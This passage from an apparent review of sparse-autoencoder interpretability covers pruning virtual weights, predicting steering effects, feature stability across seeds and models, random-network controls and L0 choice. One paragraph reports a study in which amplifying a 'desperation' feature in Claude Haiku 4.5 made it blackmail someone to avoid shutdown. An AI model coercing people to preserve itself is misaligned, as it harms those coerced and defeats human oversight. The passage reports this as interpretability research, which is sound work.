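where s is the strength of the source and p is the probability that the model gives the token. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the token is very unlikely, because a slightly higher score still leaves it very unlikely. With s = 1, a weight of 1 toward a token with a probability of 0.5 has an effectiveness of 0.125. A weight of 3 toward a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of only 0.00045. The smaller weight is nearly 280 times as effective.

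Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when the researchers delete a weight. It is positive for a weight that improves predictions and negative for one that worsens them. Helpfulness directly measures this effect on predictions, which effectiveness leaves out, but calculating it takes a lot of compute. A single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so finding whether its helpfulness is positive or negative can take a billion tokens. The researchers could calculate effectiveness for all 331 million weights but helpfulness only for samples of them.

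The size of a weight did not reliably predict either score. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights on tokens that begin Chinese characters, and these were helpful. But a feature for word endings in French and other European languages had its largest weights on Arabic script, and these were ineffective or harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moved the Arabic tokens down the list, although some harmful weights remained among the helpful ones. The separation was clear only at the very top, where the most effective helpful weight in every family of connections was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

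Large weights can also cancel out. One feature fires on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text. Position also reaches the feature through attention, with almost exactly the opposite effect, so the two inputs add up to a nearly constant value. Looking at only one of these paths would wrongly suggest that the feature responds to position.

The researchers then deleted weights, beginning with the least effective. Deleting 70 percent of them raised the loss by 0.01 nats, which means that the model typically gave the correct next token about 1 percent less probability. Deleting 85 percent raised the loss by less than 0.1 nats, or about 0.07 on the plotted curve. Deleting the smallest weights first raised the loss much more at every fraction deleted. This is strong evidence that most virtual weights in this model are nearly irrelevant to its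 predictions, and the researchers found it without using any labels.

Yet the remaining 15 percent still amount to about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Keeping only 1 percent, roughly the size of the original, hurt performance badly. A better score for choosing weights might not help much, because many of them seem to be useful. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 percent had positive average helpfulness. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because about 13 percent of the weights had no effect, and pure noise would make half of the rest, about 44 percent, look helpful. But the share of weights whose helpfulness was clearly above zero was still in the tens of percent.

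Keeping most of the benefit takes fewer weights than keeping every helpful one. The researchers estimate that 2.43 percent of the weights account for 90 percent of the total helpfulness. That is about 8 million weights, less than three times the number of parameters. Reaching 99 percent would take 13.6 percent of the weights. These estimates add up the effects of deleting weights one at a time, so they could be wrong if deleting many together has a different effect.

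Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units for a simple description. If a model has learned that tokens ending a word tend to precede tokens beginning one, writing this rule token by token takes millions of weights, but writing it for the two groups takes only one. Better units might therefore make the model much sparser, but this experiment leaves open the possibility that no units would. It covers only one small model, whose loss was still falling when training stopped.

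### Can connections predict what steering will do?

Researchers often test a feature by steering, which means amplifying or suppressing it while the model writes. Features that look alike can have different effects. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that both fire on the word "green" and promote related tokens. When they asked a model for the color of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

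The features' strongest connections by TWERA help explain the difference. The feature that had changed the answer connects to features for naming colors, including one that makes the model say "green". The other connects to features for the color codes used in web pages. When the researchers asked the model for the code for green, suppressing this second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

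A broader test used ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt when suppressed. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, ranked the candidates from most to least likely to be that feature. If the correct feature is in place r among n candidates, its normalized rank is (r − 1)/(n − 1), so 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5.

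| Information about each candidate | Average normalized rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| The same texts and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All of these | 0.355 |

Downstream features helped more than promoted tokens did, which makes sense if much of a feature's effect passes through later features. But the improvement is modest, from an average place of 2.4 in a group of four (a normalized rank of 0.457) to 2.1 (0.381). Opus ranked each group several times with the candidates in different orders, which reduces the effect of order, but there were only ten groups, so a few unusual ones could account for much of the difference. Anthropic presents the result as preliminary.

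The test was also not label-free. Opus read example texts for every candidate in all four conditions, and it needed readable information about the downstream features to judge whether they were related to the prompt. TWERA selected those features from weights and activations, but the prediction depended on their meaning. A label-free test would have to predict the effect of steering from the connections alone, for example from how strongly a feature's downstream connections lead to the tokens of the model's current answer.

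Researchers also examined several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. The model played an AI assistant that could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, which the model normally refuses to do. Only one feature had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than describing it, and only that feature made the model resort to blackmail when amplified. Someone could use the connections to identify the right feature in this case, but only after interpreting where they led.

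## Do other training runs and other models give the same structure?

A sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the random seed. If two dictionaries are trained the same way except for the seed, differences between them can't come from the network or the text. Researchers can therefore retrain a dictionary with a new seed to see how much of its structure depends on the starting weights.

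### Matching features between runs

Researchers can match each feature in dictionary A to the feature in dictionary B with the highest cosine similarity, as with dictionaries of different sizes, but two features in A can then share a match. One-to-one assignment, as in SAE Match, prevents this. The Hungarian algorithm efficiently finds the assignment with the largest total cosine similarity.

Suppose feature a₁ has a cosine of 0.9 with b₁ and 0.2 with b₂, while a₂ has 0.8 with b₁ and 0.3 with b₂. Both match b₁ best, with an average cosine of 0.85. The best one-to-one assignment pairs a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂, with an average of 0.6.

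*Position* (2025), a paper on consistency, recommends comparing two dictionaries by the average similarity of their matched features. An average near 1 is easy to interpret, but an average of 0.6 could mean that every feature has a moderately similar match, or that half have an almost perfect match and the rest have no close match. Many researchers therefore count the features whose similarity exceeds a threshold, usually 0.7. That threshold is far above chance, since the closest of 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.15 with a given feature.

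Dictionaries from different runs also take longer to become similar than to reconstruct well. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that with limited compute, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the similarity of decoder directions between runs is still within 1.5 percent of the value for random dictionaries.

### How many features reappear?

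Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK dictionaries of 32,768 features on an MLP in Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They counted a feature as shared only if it matched the same feature in the other dictionary by both encoder and decoder direction, with both cosines at least 0.7. Under this strict definition, only 42 percent of the features were shared. For a dictionary of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent.

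Across nine training runs of the Pythia dictionary with different seeds, about 35 percent of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42 percent chance of reappearing in each of the other runs, only about 1 percent (0.58⁸) would be missing from all eight. Some features must therefore be much more reproducible than others.

Larger dictionaries and higher values of k reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. On GPT-2, dictionaries trained with a penalty on activity shared more features with each other than TopK dictionaries did, even at similar sparsity. This helps explain why Leask and colleagues, who also used smaller dictionaries, found matches for 94 percent of their GPT-2 features.

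However, the advantage over TopK is disputed. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, point out that *Position* found TopK dictionaries more consistent than standard ones. Different numbers of dead features may explain part of the conflict, because a feature that never fires tends to stay near its random starting direction and so has no match in another run.

Features that appeared in more runs had better labels on average, but some that appeared in only one run also had labels that predicted their firing well. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. Its assigned partner in another run had a similarity to it of only 0.10. A single dictionary can therefore miss features that would be easy to interpret.

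Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. The good matches between neighboring layers that Balagansky and colleagues found, described in the previous section, probably depend on that shared seed.

### A stability score for each feature

Comparing two runs shows whether a feature reappeared once. To estimate how likely it is to reappear, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active per token. They took one run as the reference and computed, for each of its features,

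p̂ᵢ = (number of other runs with a match for feature i) / 95

where a match is any feature whose decoder direction has a cosine of at least 0.7 with that of feature i. They call a feature stable if p̂ᵢ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. About 52 percent of the features were stable and 10 percent unstable. The average feature reappeared in about three quarters of the runs. Requiring one-to-one matches made almost no difference.

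Unstable features fired on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones. To allow for this, the researchers compared deleting a set of random stable features with deleting four times as many unstable ones. The unstable group would fire about 1.6 times as often in total, yet deleting it did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the network's next-token predictions. Stable features thus contribute most to both, at least in this dictionary.

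The score uses no labels, but it is related to meaning. Unstable features more often respond to fragments of words, while stable ones more often respond to how words function in a sentence. Among features with reasonably accurate labels, the word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of the labels of unstable features and 11 percent of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 and 32 percent. On a test of 100 labels, GPT-5 could tell the two kinds of feature apart from their labels alone with 88 percent accuracy.

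More training didn't remove the unstable features. Their share leveled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens. The type of dictionary mattered more:

| Type of dictionary | Active per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on activity | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Penalty on activity | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
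| TopK at several sparsities | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In Gerasimov and colleagues' results, the most stable dictionaries reconstruct the activations worst at a given sparsity. But poor reconstruction can't fully explain their stability. The penalized dictionary with 91 active features is considerably more stable than the TopK dictionary with 32, even though it explains almost as much variance. It needs nearly three times as many active features to reach that level.

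### Can a space reappear without its features?

Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that when a feature is unstable, other runs represent the same part of the activation space with different features, rather than missing it entirely. They computed the main directions along which one run's unstable features are spread out, and these directions captured the unstable features of other runs nearly as well as that run's own. A classifier trained to recognize unstable features by their decoder directions also worked about as well on other runs as on the run it was trained on.

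The unstable features share a fairly large space. The effective rank of their directions, an estimate of how many dimensions they fill, was 59 to 65 percent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80 percent for the stable features. Some of that gap probably comes from group size, since there were roughly 1,600 unstable features and 8,600 stable ones, and a smaller set of random directions also has a lower effective rank.

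The researchers built synthetic data to show how a space could be reproducible when its features are not. The data had 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had directions of their own, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. When several features from the plane are present, the activation contains only their sum, which two coordinates describe completely. Many sets of directions can produce the same sum, so the data don't determine which set is correct.

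Dictionaries trained on this data recovered the 80 separate features almost perfectly with every seed. The features matched to the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time and were poor copies of the true ones. As a group, though, they had a low effective rank, and the subspaces they spanned overlapped across seeds more than expected by chance.

But the plane can't fully explain the low rate of reappearance, even here. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees, so four evenly spaced directions are enough to provide a match for every direction in a plane. If each dictionary had learned 20 different directions within the plane, nearly all of them would have counted as reappearing. The low rate suggests that many of the learned features pointed partly out of the plane. The researchers present the model as one possible mechanism, not as proof that every unstable feature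 arises this way. Concepts that lie on manifolds are another possible source of instability, since each run can divide a curve at different points.

### Which statistics can we still trust?

Seed dependence is most serious for claims about individual features. An unstable feature's density or output weights describe one run, and most other runs have no matching feature. Relatively few features have an intermediate chance of reappearing in another run, so even three extra runs are a useful check. A feature with a 95 percent chance of reappearing will appear in all three 86 percent of the time, and a feature with a 5 percent chance will be missing from all three just as often.

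A link between two features is even less likely to reappear than a single feature, because both features have to reappear. If each independently had a 42 percent chance, only about 18 percent of pairs would appear in the next run. The co-activation studies above don't rule this problem out, since they resampled the text but kept the same dictionary. Limiting a graph to stable features would help. For groups, it is better to test whether the space the features span reappears than whether each feature does.

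Statistics on a whole dictionary can be reproducible even when its features are not. For example, two sets of random directions have almost the same distribution of cosines but no features in common. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, matched features between SAEs trained from different seeds and found a mean cosine of only about 0.35. When the seed of the networks themselves varied instead, its measure of how concentrated the features' causal effects are was stable. This is encouraging for aggregate statistics, but varying the SAE's seed in both measurements would be a more direct test.

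A structure that appears in every run may still not belong to the network. All the runs use the same training loss and the same text, so an artifact such as absorption can reappear in each one.

### Making dictionaries more stable

*Archetypal SAE* (2025) proposed restricting each decoder direction to a weighted average of data points, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. A relaxed version allows small deviations. Tests on vision models suggested that the approach made dictionaries more stable while keeping much of the SAE's reconstruction advantage over older methods.

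Brzozowski and Chung argue that the stability came from the starting point. The usual implementation clusters the data with k-means and uses the resulting centers as the initial decoder directions. Every run therefore began with the same decoder, so the distance between runs was zero before training. To isolate the effect of the starting point, they gave an ordinary TopK dictionary the same start. They measured the average distance between matched features, defined as one minus their cosine.

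| Dictionary | Distance, vision model | R², vision model | Distance, Pythia-160M | R², Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The shared start alone produced closer agreement and better reconstruction than the archetypal method. In another experiment, archetypal dictionaries on Pythia-160M started from different random directions. The distance between them fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens, while ordinary TopK dictionaries reached 0.17, so the archetypal constraint seems to slow convergence.

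They also criticize using cosines on activations with a large constant offset. Directions that all contain the offset look similar whatever else they represent. In Pythia, the average cosine between k-means centers fell from 0.36 to 0.002 after the mean activation was subtracted.

This is strong evidence that the original comparison could not isolate the effect of the constraint, but the new experiments cover only images of rabbits and one layer of one language model, without a search for better settings. A fixed start can be useful in practice because it gives researchers similar dictionaries each time, but that similarity doesn't show that the data favor those features over others.

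*Aligned Training* (2026), by the same researchers, proposes a different constraint, which fixes the inner product of each feature's encoder and decoder directions at 1. If an activation is exactly z times the decoder direction d, and we ignore the offsets, the encoder direction e responds with e·(zd) = z(e·d), which equals the correct strength z only if e·d = 1. On Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, the constraint made dictionaries more similar across seeds, generally improved reconstruction, and almost eliminated dead features. Having fewer dead features may account for some of the added similarity.

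Gerasimov and colleagues combined several runs by pooling features from different seeds, removing near-duplicates, and building a new dictionary from the 16,384 most reproducible features. After brief training, this dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had fewer unstable features. But some features became less reproducible during that training, which suggests unstable directions can help with reconstruction.

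### Do different models have similar features?

Directions from two different networks can't be compared directly, because the networks may have different numbers of dimensions, and even networks with the same architecture can use different coordinates. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that two transformers trained on the same task from different seeds had activations related by what looked like a random rotation.

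Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore compared relations between features. They ran the same text through two models and paired each feature with the one in the other model whose activations correlated with it most. This requires both models to divide text into the same tokens. They then applied two measures to the decoder directions of the paired features:

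- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between all pairs of features in one model, does the same for their partners, and computes the rank correlation between the two lists.
- Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces each set of directions to its main axes, finds the combinations of axes that correlate best between the models, and averages their correlations.

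Neither measure changes if one model's space is rotated. Three features at distances of 3, 4 and 5 from each other keep those distances after a rotation, although all their coordinates may change.

Between the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA reached 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the researchers paired the same features at random. RSA was only 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairings. The two feature spaces are similar if we allow linear transformations, but the distances between individual features agree only weakly. Middle layers were generally the most similar, and the first layer showed no significant similarity to any other.

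These scores cover a minority of the features, because the researchers filtered the pairs and usually kept about 20 percent. They removed pairs that responded most strongly to punctuation, spaces or similar tokens, pairs with none of their five most activating tokens in common, and cases where several features had the same partner. The shared-token filter would still work if code numbers replaced the words, but removing punctuation requires knowing which tokens are punctuation.

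As a control, Lan and colleagues compared dictionaries for Pythia-70m with dictionaries for a copy with random weights everywhere except the token embeddings. If the text alone produced the similarity, it should have appeared here too, but both scores were very low. The control is weaker than it looks, because only about 1 percent of pairs passed the filters. These dictionaries were trained on only 100 million tokens, and similar dictionaries kept only 2 to 4 percent of their pairs even when both networks were trained.

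Two of these briefly trained dictionaries, for the same layer of the same network but with different seeds, had an average SVCCA of only 0.376, so a similarly low score between two networks would not show that the networks differ.

If the relations between features are similar enough, researchers could label the features of one model and reuse the labels in another. Lan and colleagues suggest that steering vectors might also transfer. The most promising case is a model and its fine-tuned version. For Gemma 1 2B and its instruction-tuned version, SVCCA was 0.84, and about half of the pairs passed the filters. Matching features by their relations alone would remove the need for shared tokens, but the low RSA scores suggest that distances are not yet precise enough to identify individual matches. Pairing features by their activations is more practical, but the study's filter accepted correlations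 as low as 0.1, and a label copied on the basis of such a weak correlation would need testing on the new model.

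## How much of the structure would appear without learning?

Apparent structure can come from the trained network, the text, the network's architecture, or the dictionary's training and settings. To find out which produces a pattern, a researcher can change one of them, hold the rest fixed, and measure the pattern again.

| Possible source | Null model | What it means if the pattern remains |
|---|---|---|
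| The network's training | The same network with random weights | The pattern does not require a trained network |
| The text | Fresh random noise in place of each token's vector | The pattern does not require regularities in the text |
| The architecture | A random rotation of the activations | The pattern does not depend on individual neurons |
| The dictionary's training | A dictionary with some weights frozen at random values | The pattern does not require fully learned features |
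| The dictionary's settings | Dictionaries with a different size or L0 | The pattern does not depend on one choice of settings |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for making such tests routine. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The 2025 paper reports a similar result in a language model with random weights: its activations correlate "significantly" with whether a film review is positive.

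A correction for multiple tests would probably remove those correlations. It would not help in harder cases, where an effect is far above chance but no larger than in a random network. Comparing against shuffled data, as Li and colleagues did to test their lobes, can't reveal these cases either, because shuffling destroys patterns that come from the text as well as those that come from the network.

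### Dictionaries of random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three random versions of each model:

- every weight redrawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix it belonged to
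- the same, but with the trained token vectors kept at the input and output
- the model as it was before its first training step

In a control experiment, the trained model received a new random vector for each occurrence of a token, so a word never had the same vector twice.

They then labeled 100 features from each dictionary and scored the labels by fuzzing. The random networks scored close to the trained ones, especially among the larger models, while the control was near chance. Label-free measures of reconstruction did not separate trained from random networks either. The share of variance explained was similar for both and often much lower for the control.

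Another label-free statistic, the entropy of a feature's activation across tokens, did distinguish trained networks from random ones. For each feature, Heap and colleagues added up the activation on each distinct token in the feature's strongest examples, then computed the entropy of those totals as a distribution. A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one whose activation is spread evenly over eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained networks, the average entropy rose from layer to layer. In random networks, it was generally lower and did not rise with depth. Replacing each distinct token with a code number would not change the entropy, because the only information it uses about the tokens is which ones are identical.

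Entropy and reconstruction together can distinguish trained networks, random networks and the control without labels, at least in later layers. Trained networks have good reconstruction and high entropy, random networks have good reconstruction but low entropy, and the control often has poor reconstruction and high entropy. High entropy alone is not a sign of learning, because the control's features also had high entropy and fired on many tokens with no clear connection.

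Entropy also helps explain the similar label scores. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter pointed out that random networks still produce features for single tokens, which are the easiest to label. The data support this explanation. In random networks, features with higher entropy tended to have worse labels, but trained networks also had some high-entropy features with good labels, a difference that an average score doesn't show.

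The thread also quotes an earlier control by Bricken and colleagues, who trained a dictionary on a random version of their one-layer model. They found many single-token features, along with others that fired on seemingly arbitrary subsets of contexts such as computer code. They couldn't make sense of this second group, and concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone does. This is compatible with the newer result from Heap and colleagues, who claim only that average scores can miss the difference between trained and random models.

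### Why does sparse structure survive random weights?

Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list that says which sources are active and D contains their directions. In the simplest case, the sources are just the tokens themselves. If the layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z

The directions are now the columns of WD, but z has not changed. A dictionary trained on Wx could therefore find the same sources, with the same firing rates and co-activation, even though the layer has learned nothing.

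Random layers can also roughly preserve angles. If W is large and has independent random entries, multiplying by it typically changes the cosine between two directions by no more than about 1/√n, where n is the number of output dimensions. The geometry of trained token vectors could therefore persist through random layers, so a fair test of feature geometry has to randomize the token vectors as well.

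Real layers are not linear, so Heap and colleagues also ran synthetic data through a small random network. The data came from 512 sparse sources in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. Before the network, dictionaries could represent this data much more sparsely than Gaussian noise at the same accuracy. After the network, the gap was much smaller, which suggests that the random network makes even noise look sparse. They leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve sparse structure or create it.

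Whether random models yield meaningful features may also depend on the kind of data. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which dictionaries recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. They suggest that rare words already correspond to specific meanings, while a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, isn't necessarily rare in the input.

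### Dictionaries that barely learn

Even on a trained network, a dictionary can do well with partly random features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared fully trained ones with versions whose encoder or decoder directions stayed frozen at random values. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

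These are the results for BatchTopK dictionaries with an L0 of 160:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Concept detection | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Concept detection measures how accurately a single feature detects a known property of a text, such as its topic. Causal editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject, such as which country a city is in, without altering others. Labels for the soft-frozen dictionary's features scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained dictionary's.

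Korznikov and colleagues conclude that standard evaluations can't establish that a dictionary has learned meaningful features. Their conclusion is convincing for the measures that depend on meaning. Across three layers of two models, the fully trained dictionary was significantly better at concept detection in 21 of 30 comparisons and at causal editing in 20. But it explained significantly more variance in all 30. Reconstruction, the only label-free measure of the three, was therefore the best at detecting frozen parts, but it failed to detect random networks, so a statistic can pass one of these tests and fail another.

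The soft-frozen dictionary is also less random than it sounds. If r is a feature's starting direction, the feature can move to

0.8r + 0.6t

where t is any direction perpendicular to r. It can therefore have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction it has learned, while the closest of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given target is extremely unlikely to lie within reach of any feature, but they count only cosines of at least 0.8 as within reach. The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner test. It did nearly as well as the trained dictionary at concept detection but clearly worse at causal editing.

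They chose the soft-frozen design because one dictionary already explained 80 percent of the variance after 5 percent of its training, when most of its decoder directions had barely moved. By the end of training, it explained 86 percent. The angles between features in a briefly trained dictionary may therefore mostly reflect its random initialization.

A possible objection is that features are meaningful in groups and not individually. Korznikov and colleagues reply that with five features per concept instead of one, the best frozen dictionaries were still only 3 to 8 percent worse. However, this result measures how well a few features detect a concept chosen in advance, but doesn't show whether frozen dictionaries would have the same co-activation groups or geometry.

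A dictionary can also reconstruct its data well but fail to find rare features. The synthetic experiment described earlier, in which all features were equally common, had a second version in which some were much rarer than others. All four types of dictionary explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the true features and the others only 7 to 9 percent, mostly the most common ones. The firing rates of a dictionary's features could therefore be a poor guide to how often the network's own features occur.

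### Features that copy neurons

A transcoder can get some of its structure from the architecture, because the MLP it imitates is already made of neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked for copies of neurons in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

In these models, a neuron's activation is σ(g)u, where g and u are the input's inner products with the weight vectors w_gate and w_up, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. A strongly active neuron responds mainly to the direction w_up + w_gate if u is positive and to w_up − w_gate if u is negative, so the researchers count each neuron as two possible features. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine similarity above a threshold with the corresponding directions of a single neuron. A threshold of 0.6 or 0.7 separated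 a visible cluster of such features in most transcoders, though some needed 0.9.

These cosines are far above chance. The MLP in one layer of Gemma 3 4B has 20,480 of these signed neurons, and its inputs have 2,560 dimensions. A random encoder direction would have a cosine of only about 0.08 with its closest neuron. A neuron feature also has to match the same neuron's decoder.

Neuron features were rare in the early layers of Gemma 3 models, but in the late layers they made up from 6 percent of the dictionary in the smallest model to 37 percent in the largest. They fired much more often than other features there, so they accounted for 58 to 83 percent of all feature activations.

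Three label-free comparisons suggest that these copies are the transcoder's best-supported features:

- In TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, most features that reappeared with another seed were neuron features, except at the largest width. A transcoder with about a million features had only 22,000 that reappeared, roughly the number of signed neurons.
- Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how small changes in the input affect the outputs of the transcoder and the MLP. The transcoder's response matrix had a cosine of about 0.3 with the MLP's. Neuron features alone matched that figure, while the other features reached only about 0.05.
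- In TopK transcoders, the encoder directions of other features stayed closer to their random start, with a median cosine of 0.48, while the median for neuron features was close to zero. In a JumpReLU transcoder, however, most live features moved far from their start, whether they matched neurons or not.

Neuron features are not artifacts, since training gave the neurons their weights, but a researcher could have studied them without a transcoder. It therefore makes sense to check whether the neurons also have a structure before crediting a transcoder with discovering it. Some patterns do appear in transcoder features but not in neurons. For 76 percent of 1,500 two-word phrases, the strongest example of the best-matching transcoder feature contained the phrase, compared with almost none for neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the network itself represents these phrases as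 separate features.

The share of neuron features also depends on how training begins. When the researchers initialized the encoder with noisy copies of neuron directions, 92 percent of features ended up with an encoder direction whose cosine similarity to a neuron was above 0.5, compared with 11 percent from a random start. Training from the neuron directions also reached the same loss faster. Two dictionaries can therefore fit the network about equally well and have very different structures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this problem non-identifiability, and comparing with a random network does not solve it.

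### When L0 is wrong

Researchers can usually choose L0 freely, but a bad choice can itself create structure. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show that a dictionary with too few active features mixes correlated features.

Suppose a and b are perpendicular directions, and a is present on 40 percent of all tokens but on 70 percent of the tokens where b is present. The dictionary's constant offset can supply the average amount, 0.4a. If b's feature is active and the dictionary cannot also activate a's feature, the reconstruction is still missing 0.3a on average, so the squared error is lowest when b's feature points along b + 0.3a. If a is instead present on only 10 percent of b's tokens, the best direction is b − 0.3a. In both cases b's feature becomes a mixture of the two directions, and the sign of a in that mixture matches the sign of the correlation between a and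 b.

The same thing happened in synthetic data with five features, an average of two active at a time. A dictionary with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. At an L0 of 1.8, the learned features included parts of other features they correlated with, even when training started from the correct solution.

These wrong features have lower reconstruction error than the correct ones. In a larger example with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a dictionary with an L0 of 5. Its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct directions at the same L0, and all its features were mixed. With an L0 of 18, some features were also mixed, but many were still correct.

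Since mixed features share components, their directions overlap more. To detect this, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average the absolute cosine over all pairs of decoder directions and compare dictionaries of the same size at different L0s. In the synthetic data, this average was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Features were also best at detecting known concepts at an L0 of about 200. Many public dictionaries have an L0 below 100.

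The researchers also project activations onto the decoder directions and plot the results. Mixed features respond a little to many unrelated inputs, which widens the peak around zero. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the peak was wide at an L0 of 10 or 2,000 and narrow at 200. At 750 it was even narrower, but a separate hump of high values appeared. They suspect that this L0 is too high for some features and too low for others.

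Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the average cosine mainly for ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low, since the minimum can be broad. A low average also doesn't prove that the features are right. Random directions in Gemma 2 2B would have an average absolute cosine of only about 0.017, so a dictionary with a frozen random decoder would have a very low average at any L0.

A low L0 could affect results described earlier. For example, Li and colleagues found the match between lobes and directions in a layer-12 dictionary for Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of 41. If that is too low, training would have made the directions of features that fire together more similar, which could explain part of the match. Repeating the analysis with an L0 near 200 would test this.

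### Which label-free statistics remain untested?

Researchers have measured only a few label-free statistics on these null models. Besides reconstruction and token entropy, they include the uneven crowding of feature directions (Borobia and colleagues) and the similarity between models (Lan and colleagues).

There seem to be no published random-network or frozen-dictionary tests of the shape of the density distribution, co-activation graphs, parent-child hierarchies, lobes, searches for manifolds or the shapes of output weights. Lobes are a particular concern because Li and colleagues counted co-activation over whole blocks of text. Code and prose use different tokens, so a random network's single-token features could easily form separate lobes for them. If the token vectors were also random, the lobes should no longer match the features' directions, so testing for that match would be more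 informative than testing for lobes alone.

### Controls for a claim about structure

These cases suggest several controls for a claim that some structure belongs to a trained network:

1. Repeat the analysis on a network with random weights, with and without its trained token vectors. Report the size of the difference, since a result far above shuffled data may be just as strong in the random network. Partly trained versions of the network can show when the structure appears.
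2. Repeat it with the dictionary's encoder or decoder frozen at random values, and check how far the trained features have moved from their starting directions.
3. Run the same analysis on the network's neurons and token vectors, to see whether the dictionary adds anything.
4. Vary L0 and the size of the dictionary. Treat a link between co-activation and direction with suspicion if it weakens as L0 rises.
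5. Retrain with different seeds and different kinds of starting weights.
6. Intervene on the structure in the trained network and compare the effect with that of a random set of features with similar firing rates and strengths.

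## What can be done with unnamed features, and when are names needed?

Many practical uses of a dictionary start with a search that needs no labels, such as finding the features that differ between two models. Names usually become necessary when someone has to interpret the results or act on them.

### Comparing two models

Developers turn a base model into a chat assistant by training it further, and researchers would like to know what that training changed. A crosscoder is a dictionary trained on the activations of both models at once. Each feature has a single strength on each token but two decoder directions, one per model. If a feature helps to reconstruct only the chat model's activations, its direction for the base model should shrink to zero. The usual statistic therefore compares the lengths of the two directions:

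Δ = ½ · (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

Δ is 0 for a feature found only in the base model, 0.5 for one with equal lengths in both models, and 1 for one found only in the chat model. A feature with length 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model has a Δ of 0.95.

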